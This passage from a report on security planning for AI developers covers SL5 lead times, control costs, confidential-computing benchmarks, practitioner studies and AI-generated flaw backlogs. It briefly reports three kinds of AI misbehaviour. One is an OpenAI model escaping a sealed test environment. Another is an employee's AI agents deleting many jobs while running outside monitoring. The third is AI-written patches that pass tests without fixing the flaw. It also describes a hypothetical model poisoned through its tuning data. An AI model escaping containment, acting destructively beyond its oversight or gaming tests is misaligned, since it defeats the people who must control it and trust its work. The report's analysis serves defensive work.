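| Screening of all outside data for hidden attacks | Reliable detection is an unsolved research problem | Whether the research will succeed |

Chips are the clearest case of work that nobody can hurry. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and that chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Once a chip is on sale, a customer can't add a missing feature, however much money it has. A developer therefore has to give the chipmaker its requirements while engineers are still designing the chip. One gap lets an attacker leak data by combining permitted operations. The developer may be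 able to work around it without the chipmaker's help by running only larger blocks of code that it has already checked for leaks, but this complicates its own engineering.

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate the cost of any of the requirements. The only sum of money they mention is the attacker's budget of up to $1 billion. They do describe how the requirements would restrict operations. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Each enclave has to fit in one facility and can't have a direct network link to another, so a transfer too large for the output limit has to travel on encrypted disks. This may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. One idea, which they call speculative, is to train at separate sites and carry the updates between them once a day.

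The choice of site is therefore one of the earliest security decisions, although it is unlikely to appear in a security budget. A company that spreads its chips over three sites in 2027 to find enough electricity might be unable to train its largest model at SL5 in 2029. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) also warns of threats that arise when several data centres train a model together, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

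The standard is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of controls and covers 43 of them. Unlike the overlays NIST is writing, it gives some guidance on sequence, because Thiergart and colleagues chose the controls for their long lead times. But they don't estimate how long any control takes or mark which controls depend on others, so a developer can't use it to draw up a schedule like the one for the six jobs. Some of the controls, such as an inventory of suppliers, shouldn't take years.

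The March version also leaves out protections specifically against misbehaviour by a company's own AI models, though Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to provide much of the same protection. Postponing this work looks riskier now, because OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment a few months later. If containing a model requires its own changes to chips or buildings, the company should send those requests to suppliers along with its other security requests.

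The work has continued since March. According to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training programme, the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST lists a talk on the SL5 overlay and another on a RAND standard for SL3. The SL3 standard may be useful to more companies in the near term. Thiergart (*Security*, May 2025) informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or establishing themselves at SL3, and that some were well behind.

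### Buying early or waiting

A company often has to order items with long lead times before it knows whether it will need them. The models that would justify the expense may be years from reaching any capability threshold, or the company may decide to publish their weights rather than protect them.

Suppose secure hardware costs $10 million. If a company needs the hardware but has not ordered it, the company must pause work on its best model until the hardware arrives, which costs $40 million. Besides ordering now or waiting, the company can reserve a delivery slot with a $1 million deposit, which counts towards the price but is lost if the company cancels.

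| | Total cost if needed | Total cost if not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order now | $10 million | $10 million |
| Wait | $50 million | Nothing |
| Reserve with a deposit | $10 million | $1 million |

Ordering the hardware now is cheaper on average than waiting if the chance of needing it is above 20%. That threshold rises to about 27% if there is a one-in-four chance that the hardware will be obsolete when the company needs it, in which case the company must buy again and pause anyway. Reserving hardware is better than waiting if the chance of needing it is above 2.4% and the reserved hardware is certain to be usable. Reserving can therefore make sense even when SL5 seems unlikely to be necessary, provided that suppliers sell reservations.

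The case for waiting is strongest for items that become outdated quickly or whose specifications may change. Companies replace AI chips every few years, so a chip bought in 2026 may be too slow for the models of 2029. Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise their requirements significantly. They haven't settled how strong the shielding around the racks must be, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A company that follows the March version could spend heavily on shielding that a later version doesn't require.

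The case for starting early is strongest for data centre buildings. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that adding security at the outset is simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary. Operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, so many of the buildings that will hold the models of 2029 are being designed now. Shielding left out of the designs may be very expensive to add later.

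A sensible compromise is to commit early to work that is inexpensive or will stay useful. Telling a chipmaker which security features the company will want costs far less than buying chips. A shielded hall can stay useful through several generations of hardware, and the company can leave it empty until it knows which chips to install. A vetting programme does not become obsolete, although staff may resent it if the company never develops a model that needs it.

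SL5 may still not be ready in time. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, concedes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path SL5 will probably not exist before AI can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for the situation where AI can do this. Anthropic's earliest plausible date for such automation, early 2027, is at least a year before the task force's target. Even a company with all the slow items in place could need up to six months to switch to SL5, whereas OpenAI decided to restrict Astra based on test results from the preceding few days.

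No rule would make a company use the option, either, and none of the four company policies compared earlier commits its company to SL5 at any threshold. Early investment still has some value if its results arrive late, because later models will need protection too and partial measures make attacks harder. But it doesn't replace the 18-week chain, which can protect the weights before any of the slow items arrive.

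### A national plan for SL5

The slowest and most expensive items may be beyond any single company. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank IFP, proposes that the US government coordinate the work. Sella Nevo, who wrote it, was also first author of RAND's 2024 report. Under the proposal, the White House would lead several agencies in a two-to-three-year programme covering hardware, software, staff, facilities, and services such as realistic test attacks by intelligence agencies.

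Nevo starts from lead time, arguing that if US national security came to depend tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to protect them. Nevo doubts that companies will close this gap alone, since much of the harm would fall on others. For example, if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer.

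Under the plan for facilities, agencies would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether they could convert existing buildings. They would then fund small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train large ones from scratch. The government would build full-scale sites only after that, and it would own and operate them in partnership with companies, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Nevo expects full construction to cost tens of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown.

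This order limits the losses if the plan is wrong. The study could stop the project before construction begins, and the pilots could reveal design faults while they are cheap to fix. The pilots would also give companies an emergency site for securing a model found to be dangerous only after training. A small site that is ready when a company gets a surprising test result may be more useful than a large one that opens two years later.

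Doing the steps in sequence also takes longer. Nevo doesn't say how long any step would take, so it's hard to tell whether a full-scale site could open within the programme's two to three years. The government could save time by choosing land and arranging electricity during the pilots, but it would waste some money if the pilots failed. It could also start much of the other work immediately. Nevo recommends auditing AI companies' software, setting up test sites for secure hardware and improving staff screening, and argues that each is worthwhile even without a national programme.

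Nevo also argues that creating the option of SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That is probably right for research and testing, but less convincing for full-scale sites, which would compete with ordinary data centres for chips, electricity and specialised builders.

### A staged plan for smaller teams

A developer with two security engineers needs a short list of things to do this year and has little use for plans to stop foreign intelligence services. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, divides its general catalogue of 153 safeguards into three Implementation Groups. CIS's *Essential Cyber Hygiene* explains that CIS created the groups because users kept asking what to do first, and that the groups reflect how difficult and costly the safeguards are.

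Every organisation starts with the first group, IG1, and adds the others if its size, data and likely attackers make them necessary. CIS's *Implementation Groups* lists what each group contains.

| Group | Safeguards added | Examples that matter to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| IG1 | 56 | Inventories of machines and data, access lists, multifactor login for administrators, isolated backups |
| IG2 | 74 | Encryption of stored sensitive data, separate storage by sensitivity, central logs, secure software development |
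| IG3 | 23 | Records of who opens sensitive data, tools that block leaks, security testing of applications |

The CIS Implementation Groups put several prerequisites in the right order. An AI developer that follows them will list its data and set up access rules before it buys monitoring tools. It will also back up its model weights early, because isolated backups are in IG1, the first group.

They fit AI developers less well in other respects. CIS describes a typical IG1 organisation as having limited security expertise and low-sensitivity data, mainly about employees and finances. A start-up with a valuable private model has a similar staff, but its data is as sensitive as an IG3 organisation's. If it follows the groups strictly, it will complete 130 safeguards before it begins recording who opens its weights, a step RAND expects of a developer even at SL1. It will also leave all the safeguards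 for secure software development until IG2, although it makes software.

The start-up can fix this by finishing IG1 and then applying a few later safeguards early, to the weight store alone. Encrypting one store, keeping it separate and logging access to it is much less work than doing the same across the whole company.

CIS has begun to adapt the catalogue to AI. The *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (CIS, 2026) explains how the safeguards apply to text-based models, from training to retirement, and adds topics such as tracking where models and datasets came from. It is mainly for companies that build language models into their business systems. In July, CIS (2026) released a spreadsheet that teams can use to assign owners to safeguards and track progress, which is useful when two people share the work with researchers.

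None of the 153 safeguards covers constructing buildings or designing chips, so the groups don't account for work with very long lead times. A small developer that rents its computers can ignore most such work, but signing dates for supplier contracts still set deadlines. Under the CIS scheme, putting security requirements into those contracts is an IG2 task. If the developer is about to sign a three-year agreement for its training cluster, it should do that task before finishing IG1, because its next chance to ask for confidential computing may be three years away.

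## What strict controls cost in speed and money

A control remains a burden after engineers build it, because people have to work under it every day. Controls on model weights are particularly disruptive. Researchers learn about a model largely by inspecting, copying and changing it, and Booth and colleagues call AI development "still much more of an art than an exact science". Yet they recommend that people have only indirect access to weights.

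A researcher may want to read the weights to find out why a model fails at arithmetic, copy a checkpoint to another cluster to compare two training methods, or alter one layer to see what changes. A thief or saboteur would do much the same things. Any rule that stops the thief from copying a checkpoint also stops the researcher, unless the company provides another way to run the experiment.

### Anthropic's bill for ASL-3

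Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3, the security standard it adopted as its models approached a weapons threshold, describes how the company tried to limit this disruption. Anthropic added more than 100 controls. It had expected security to need 5% to 10% of its employees, and 5.2% were working on security or related jobs when the standard took effect. That figure excludes the time other employees spend waiting for approvals or adapting experiments, which Anthropic did not report.

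These costs will continue, since Anthropic still planned in October 2026 to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

Newer safeguards have slowed research more visibly. In 2026 Anthropic paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where models learn by trial and reward, for several weeks while it built a monitoring system. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments had to wait for a manual review. OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model had a similar effect that August. Both pauses were partly meant to contain the models themselves, so they show how much late safeguards can slow research, not how much theft protection normally does.

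### Access only through an interface

When researchers can reach the weights only through an interface, work that the interface's designers didn't foresee suffers most. Researchers can easily run the model on a new set of questions, but they can't record what happens inside one layer until an engineer adds that function. A researcher with an unusual idea may wait weeks for the function or drop the idea.

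Developers can reduce the burden by building in common operations, such as tuning a model, comparing two checkpoints and reading selected internal values. They can also let researchers write and debug experiments on a small or openly published model, with full access to its files, and then submit the finished experiments to the protected model. This second approach works less well for research on abilities that only the largest models have.

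Anthropic has not reported how much its research would slow if all interaction with its models, including internal research and training, went through an interface instead of using the raw weights. In February 2026, 19 months after NIST recommended indirect access, the company still regarded this complete version as an experiment and listed a pilot of it among its possible security projects. In April it chose two other projects.

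Developers also need to guard the interfaces to their models. The contractors who improperly obtained a key to Anthropic's models never reached the weights, but The Next Web reports that their access remained open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models.

### Approval by a second person

Under Anthropic's 2025 system, an employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic gave no figures for how many requests employees make or how long they wait.

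Waiting for approval probably costs more than the approver's time. Suppose a company handles 100 access requests a week and each takes an approver five minutes, for a total of a little over eight hours. If a training run on 10,000 chips fails at 3 a.m., and each chip costs $2 an hour, every hour that the engineer waits for permission to open the checkpoint wastes $20,000. Paying an approver to be on call overnight would be much cheaper.

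A company can also reduce the number of requests. It can approve a whole working session instead of each action, although a longer session gives an intruder who takes it over more time. It can review an automated job once and then let it run unchanged. Moving routine experiments to the interface helps most, because researchers then don't need to ask for approval.

Fewer access requests also improve security. In 2025 Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and it excluded these insiders from the threats that ASL-3 had to stop. Each employee who no longer needs to request access therefore leaves the excluded group.

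Anthropic applied similar rules to code. Some changes to its most sensitive code needed extra reviews, and its model Claude helped with routine reviews, especially for less sensitive files and for small updates to changes that a reviewer had already approved. The company said these measures did not significantly reduce engineering speed, but it published no comparison. Using AI this way is sensible for low-risk files, but it would weaken the protection of code that controls access to weights if people began to approve whatever the model had approved.

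### Limits on how much data can leave

Output limits protect model weights by making such large files slow to export, but they also slow down researchers who need to export large files. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a full record takes up 2 megabytes per token, or 2 gigabytes for a 1,000-token document. Under a limit of one megabyte per second, exporting that record would take 33 minutes, and a study of 1,000 documents would take more than three weeks.

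The remedy is to analyze the data inside the protected system and export only the results, since a table of averages or a chart takes a fraction of a second to export. The company then has to supply computers and software inside that system, and researchers have to work there instead of on their own machines.

Customers' traffic is much lighter. In a 2026 test of a server with eight AI chips, the fastest setting produced about 6,000 tokens a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 24 kilobytes a second, so 40 such servers would fit within the one-megabyte limit. But a company with 1,000 servers would send out about 24 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could steal a one-terabyte model in under twelve hours. The limit should therefore apply to each small group of servers rather than to the whole company.

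Some transfers of weights are legitimate, such as those to a cloud company that serves the model to its own customers. These transfers need a separate, faster route, which a thief will look for. Requiring a second person's approval for them is less burdensome than requiring it for daily research, because they are rarer.

In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls. To introduce them, its engineers had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, which also helped them detect intrusions. The company expected to lower the limits over time.

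The limits were also a step towards isolated networks. By October 2026, Anthropic was running workloads in prototype isolated environments to measure how much they reduced productivity. Its update that month did not include results. Anthropic planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. This is a reasonable place to start if those systems send out so little data.

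### Running models inside protected hardware

Confidential computing keeps a running model's memory encrypted with keys that the machine's administrators, such as a cloud company's staff, don't have. The hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, so that the owner can check it before anyone releases the key to the weights. Data is also encrypted as it travels between the main processor and the GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing for AI) and, on newer systems, between GPUs.

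None of this restricts a researcher who is logged in inside the protected area, so confidential computing complements an interface and can't replace one.

An early study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that protected training steps on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average as steps without protection, and about 42 times as long for one language model, GPT-2-XL. Sending the data in fewer, larger batches reduced this to about three times. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because NVIDIA had not yet released the software needed for protected training on several GPUs and the researchers had to imitate the encryption between GPUs with their own code.

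The slowdown is much smaller when running a finished model. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput (tokens produced per second) on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The loss shrank as they processed more requests together or used longer inputs. They also point out that the main mathematical alternative, computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, can be up to 10,000 times slower.

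In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested newer B200 GPUs by running the same work on the same machine with confidential computing on and off.

| Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software | 35% to 39% less throughput |
| Running a model on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% less |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% less |
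| The same model on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% less |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% less |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | 13% more time, or 24% with less precise numbers |

Most of the large loss on one GPU comes from software. Under protection, each instruction the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and producing one token can require about 180 instructions. In a synthetic test, sending the instructions one by one made each step 2.4 times as long, while bundling them together added only 4%. The loss on several GPUs comes mainly from encrypting the data they exchange. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved that loss and kept 94% of the speed.

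Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may profit if customers believe that protection adds little overhead. Their paired tests are well designed, and Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich also found single-digit percentage overhead when running a model. Neither group tested whether the protection stops a real attacker.

The tests also used a single machine, whereas companies train their largest models on thousands of GPUs in many machines. Protection blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to take a slower route through the main processors. The 13% figure is therefore probably too low for a large training run. Even at that rate, a $100 million, 90-day run would cost about $13 million more in computing time and last 12 days longer. If the protection's only benefit were to prevent a theft that would cause $500 million of harm, it would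 have to cut the chance of theft by at least 2.6 percentage points to be worth the money.

Strict controls burden researchers more than customers. Loading a model into a protected GPU is slow because the data passes through an encrypted link. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models were repeatedly swapped in and out of one H100, throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so protection cut it by 31% to 41%. A researcher comparing 50 checkpoints swaps models like this, while a product may keep one model loaded for weeks. Protection also disables the tools engineers use to find slow calculations, because those tools could leak data.

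Companies may also need spare capacity. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss of throughput, but when protected, the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

A developer can avoid much of the cost by using protected hardware, with adapted software, only for finished models at first and moving training onto it later. Until then, the weights are exposed during training, so the training cluster needs stronger access rules and monitoring. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of confidential computing for all its model research and development as a possible project but did not choose it.

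### When a flaw is in the model itself

Booth and colleagues mention the cost of retraining a model to fix a flaw under task RV.2.2. The developer can also return to an earlier version, add a safeguard outside the model (such as a filter on its outputs), or withdraw the model.

Suppose a company learns that somebody poisoned the data it used to tune a coding model. When a request mentions certain rare software packages, the model writes insecure code. The company expects this to cause $2 million of harm a week, including harm to customers, and plans to replace the model in 20 weeks anyway. It has these options:

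- Repeating the tuning and the tests would take eight weeks and cost $12 million.
- The previous version doesn't have the flaw, but customers like it less, so using it would cost $700,000 a week in lost sales.
- A filter would take a week and $500,000 to build and would prevent 80% of the harm.
- Withdrawing the model would cost $3 million a week in lost sales.

| Response | Cost to the company | Remaining harm | Total over 20 weeks |
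|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |
| Withdraw the model until it is retrained | $36 million | $0 | $36 million |
| Retrain, using the old version for a week and then the filter | $13.2 million | $2.8 million | $16 million |
| Use the old version throughout | $14 million | $0 | $14 million |
| Build the filter and keep the model running | $0.5 million | $9.6 million | $10.1 million |
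| Use the old version for a week, then the filter | $1.2 million | $7.6 million | $8.8 million |

The cheapest response is to switch to the old version at once and return to the current model when the filter is ready. Retraining would be worth the money only if the company planned to keep the model for more than 38 weeks. If the filter stopped less than about two thirds of the harm, using the old version throughout would be cheaper. The company may not know how well the filter works until attackers have tried to get past it.

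If the old version had the same flaw and the expected harm were above about $15 million a week, the company should withdraw the model until it finished retraining. A developer that has published its weights has fewer options, because it can't filter or withdraw the copies that other people run.

Strict access rules can slow the repair. In this example, each day spent waiting for permission to restore the old version costs about $190,000. To avoid the wait, the company could let the engineer on duty restore it whenever the expected harm exceeds the lost sales. A second person could review the decision the next morning. The company should also store the old version's filters and settings with it, since those made for the newer model may not work with the old one.

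### Handling exceptions

Some work will not fit even well-designed rules. Booth and colleagues expect developers to justify relaxing or waiving any security requirement, and to document the parts of a model that secure practices don't cover. The record of each exception should also include an owner, an end date and a substitute control, because a temporary exception can easily last for years.

Engineers may be unable to use their usual tools to find out why a new model runs much more slowly than expected on protected hardware.

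| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | The measuring tools don't work while protection is on |
| Owner | The head of the performance team |
| End date | Fourteen days from approval, when access ends automatically |
| Substitute control | An isolated machine with a strict output limit, two engineers present, and the disk erased afterwards |

The owner should be someone who can get the problem fixed, not just the engineer who asked. The security team should first look for a way to avoid the exception. Here, the engineers could try a copy of the model with random numbers in place of its weights, which has nothing worth stealing and often runs at nearly the same speed. They would need the real weights only if the slowdown didn't appear in the copy.

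An exception should expire on its end date unless someone makes a new decision to extend it. If a team keeps renewing the same exception, the company probably needs to change the tool or the rule. In 2025 Anthropic planned to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls and track whether staff resolved them on time. A drop in exceptions is a good sign only if staff still request them when they need them. Otherwise, they may have given up on the experiment or found a way around the rule.

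### Do strict rules lead staff to work around them?

The developers' accounts contain little evidence on this. Anthropic listed exceptions and "bypasses" among the things it wanted to reduce in 2025, so some bypasses existed. It did not explain who created them or why, and a bypass can be an authorised emergency route.

The contractors who obtained a key deliberately got around a restriction, and The Next Web reports that they used the models for things outside their assigned work. But that account doesn't suggest that slow approvals or awkward tools drove them to it. Other gaps come from mistakes, and Anthropic has been building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards than it intends.

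Asad and Grunseid argue that most operators would forgo protection if it halved a system's speed. That is plausible, but they did not survey any operators, and a management decision to reject a control is different from an employee secretly evading one.

A developer can collect better evidence about its own staff by counting the copies of model weights outside approved storage and timing common experiments, both before it introduces a rule and three months later. If experiments take longer and stray copies have increased, the rule may be pushing people towards workarounds, and a faster approved route will probably help more than a stricter rule.

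## What development teams do in practice

Most studies of how development teams choose their security work are small, and most of the teams studied build products on other companies' models. The evidence is weakest for the companies that train the largest models, which have the most to protect, because it comes mainly from their own descriptions of their practice.

### Early interviews and surveys

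The first studies looked at attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning a model's training data. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. Even in those fields, most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to protect their models. Boenisch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 after studying 72 practitioners, who put working features first and gave security little attention.

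*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, found that companies had more defences if they had faced threats or expected to become a target. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for a 2023 study and found that many could not judge the risk well enough to make a decision, and that their companies' goals favoured other work.

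*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes practitioners' awareness of machine learning security as generally low and attributes this partly to how little universities teach about it. It adds that people who treat machine learning security as ordinary IT security can overestimate their existing defences.

The early samples provide little evidence about today's AI developers. Only two of the 28 organisations in Kumar's sample built their systems from scratch, and none was a start-up.

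### Teams that build on other companies' models

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build AI agents. The main survey results cover 86 agents in use or on trial. About 70% of these agents relied on prompting an existing model rather than changing its weights. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 used closed models, which leaves the supplier responsible for protecting the weights.

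Reliability was the biggest challenge for these teams, and they put the quality and correctness of an agent's work before security. They handled security mainly by limiting what the agent could do. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Interviewed teams also reported releasing agents to colleagues first, because mistakes do less harm inside the company. Both limits make an agent more reliable as well as more secure, which probably helps explain their popularity. A security engineer may find it easier to get time for a control if it also solves a problem the product team already has.

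Sometimes a security requirement settles a decision without any ranking. Three of the 20 interviewed teams used open models, either to save money or because regulations stopped them from sharing sensitive data. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about using agents to write software, and found that data confidentiality was one of four recurring barriers. A company that holds back an agent for this reason loses productivity, and that loss is unlikely to appear in its security budget.

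*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) covers teams that build coding agents and lists safety trade-offs among their six main challenges. The participants described their own products, so they may have been too optimistic, and 15 of the 20 came from large technology companies. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) tested whether companies' security policies deal properly with attacks on machine learning and found no support for the idea that they do. That sample was small too, so the result is a reason to check a company's policy but doesn't prove that most policies fall short.

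Much of this research comes from universities, which have less to gain from alarming results than companies that sell security products. But relying on volunteers can also bias a sample. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through events and professional networks, and a team that had just had a serious breach might well have declined to talk.

### Staff, budgets and the effect of ratings

None of these studies was designed to measure how much companies spend on AI security, who is in charge of it or how many teams follow a named framework such as NIST's. The most concrete staffing figure in the developers' own accounts comes from Anthropic, which reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs in May 2025.

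Smaller companies can't simply copy that percentage. It would give a company of 1,000 people a security staff of 52, and a start-up of 50 people a staff of two or three. Yet setting up access rules for one store of model weights might take about the same amount of work at both.

Neither these studies nor the developers' accounts contain direct evidence that a published rating changed what any team spent. A manager may well have used a High rating from NIST to win a budget argument, but nobody has documented it. The nearest case is Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3, but the company was following its own policy and working to a deadline based on its own forecast. NIST's ratings have no deadline, and developers face no penalty for ignoring them.

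If NIST removes the priority ratings from its newer profile, researchers could test whether ratings matter by asking companies that use the profile how they divided their budgets before and after the change. Researchers would need to start collecting the figures now, while the published draft still has its ratings.

### Three incidents and the tasks that failed

Incidents offer another check on the ratings. Three of the cases described earlier correspond roughly to tasks in NIST's 2024 profile.

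| Incident | What went wrong | Closest task | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors got a key to Anthropic's models without permission (discovered April 2026) | Access controls failed, and the company learned of it from a tip | Least privilege (PS.1.1); continuous monitoring (PO.5.3) | Both High |
| An Anthropic employee's AI agents deleted a large number of jobs (reported August 2026) | The agents ran outside the monitoring system | Continuous monitoring (PO.5.3) | High |
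| An OpenAI model escaped a test environment (2026) | The barrier around the environment had an unknown flaw | Separating and protecting environments (PO.5.1) | High |

The incidents' matches with High tasks do not establish that NIST rated the right tasks High. Because 21 of the 48 tasks are High, three tasks picked at random would all be High about 8% of the time. Most incidents also fit several tasks, which makes a High match much easier to find. The contractors' case fits less well than the others because the profile excludes the operation of finished AI systems.

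Anthropic had access controls and monitoring when its two incidents happened, but they didn't cover a supplier's platform in one case and a cluster in the other. A higher rating would not have helped, because a rating indicates that monitoring is important but doesn't identify the machines that lack it. To find those machines, a company needs a complete list of its systems and of who or what can use them. NIST's closest advice is the note about adding models to an inventory, which comes under the task on archives, which is rated Low, and doesn't mention clusters or agents.

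The profile treats its AI-specific advice on separating environments as only a consideration. The OpenAI case suggests that a developer testing models with strong hacking abilities should treat it as a requirement. Even that might not have stopped the model's escape, because OpenAI had isolated the environment and the model used a flaw that nobody knew about.

### More flaws than people can repair

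A developer that ranks its work well can still fall behind if people report flaws faster than its engineers can fix them. In 2026 the number of recorded flaws in all kinds of software more than doubled. The security company VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

| Source of the count | Recorded flaws | Flaws that attackers exploited |
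|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 100,222 in 2026 by 13 November | 1,363, or about 1.4% |
| Cisco Talos | Up 105% in a year | Additions to the US government's list up 37% |
| Google | 5,045 in January 2026; 10,740 in August | 141 in the first eight months of 2026; 127 in all of 2025 |

VulnCheck's figures come from KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German IT site's article that gives the 2025 total as 48,150. The Talos figures come from Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026), and Google's come from Greig's *Google* (2026), a news report. The three companies define an exploited flaw differently, so their totals are not comparable. All three also sell security products or services and benefit when customers worry about attacks. Still, in all three counts, attackers use only a small fraction of recorded flaws, and the number they use is rising.

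Finding more flaws doesn't help a team that has no time to repair them. Suppose a developer's scanner produces 100 reports a week. Its engineers have time to check 40 of them, of which 20 are real, and to repair 10. After ten weeks they have repaired 100 flaws. If the scanner produced 200 reports a week, they would still repair 100 flaws and would leave another 1,000 reports unread. If the same engineers checked only 30 reports a week and spent the time saved on repairs, they could fix all 15 real flaws they found each week, or 150 in ten weeks.

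### Anthropic's record of reported flaws

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, part of which it runs under the name Project Glasswing, shows the same problem on a much larger scale. The published cases include flaws in Linux, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL, software that many AI developers depend on. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
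| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Not all reports went through every stage. Maintainers received 3,225 of them directly, without the outside review. But the number of people available limits every stage. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic was holding back many confirmed ones because it lacked the capacity to report them. Maintainers had patched 12% of those it reported. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models find.

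VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity gave a harsher assessment, counting only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this count is lower than the figure of 629. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the 217 includes only entries that the ledger labels "fixed".

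The choice of figure matters most when measuring the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November. Anthropic's wider count of patched flaws rose by 208 in about two months, from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. Even at that faster rate, maintainers would need about three and a half years to patch the 4,458 flaws already reported but not yet fixed.

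Some of those reports will never need a patch. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published by early November, the curl project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and still had nine to assess. VulnCheck cites these results to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, but that figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. The curl results instead show that sending unchecked reports leaves the checking to maintainers.

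Maintainers seem to fix more flaws when reports are checked before they are sent. KIberblick also runs a small flaw-finding project, which verifies every finding and sends maintainers a way to reproduce it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are self-reported, and KIberblick may have chosen more responsive projects, so the contrast with Anthropic's 12% is only suggestive.

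These figures suggest that NIST's Medium rating for analysing flaws (RV.2.1) is out of date. When reports were scarcer, analysis was perhaps a small step between two tasks rated High, collecting reports and responding to them. Now it can delay all the work that follows, so a developer that receives many AI-generated reports should probably treat it as High.

### Can AI do the repairs?

AI could remove the bottleneck if it repaired flaws as well as it finds them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well two models patched six serious flaws in real software. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked some ways to exploit a flaw but not others, or added code that passed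 the tests without removing the cause.

The three researchers work for 1Password, which sells security software, and they chose difficult flaws. They began in May 2026, so newer models may do better. The result still matters because an incomplete patch can be worse than none if the team closes the case and stops watching for attacks. A team that uses AI to write patches should keep enough engineers to review them, and count a flaw as repaired only after that review.

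Deploying a patch also takes time. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, even if few users have installed it. An AI developer with a large training cluster may have to interrupt a run to install the update, or accept the risk until the run ends.

### Why known attacks can outrank severity

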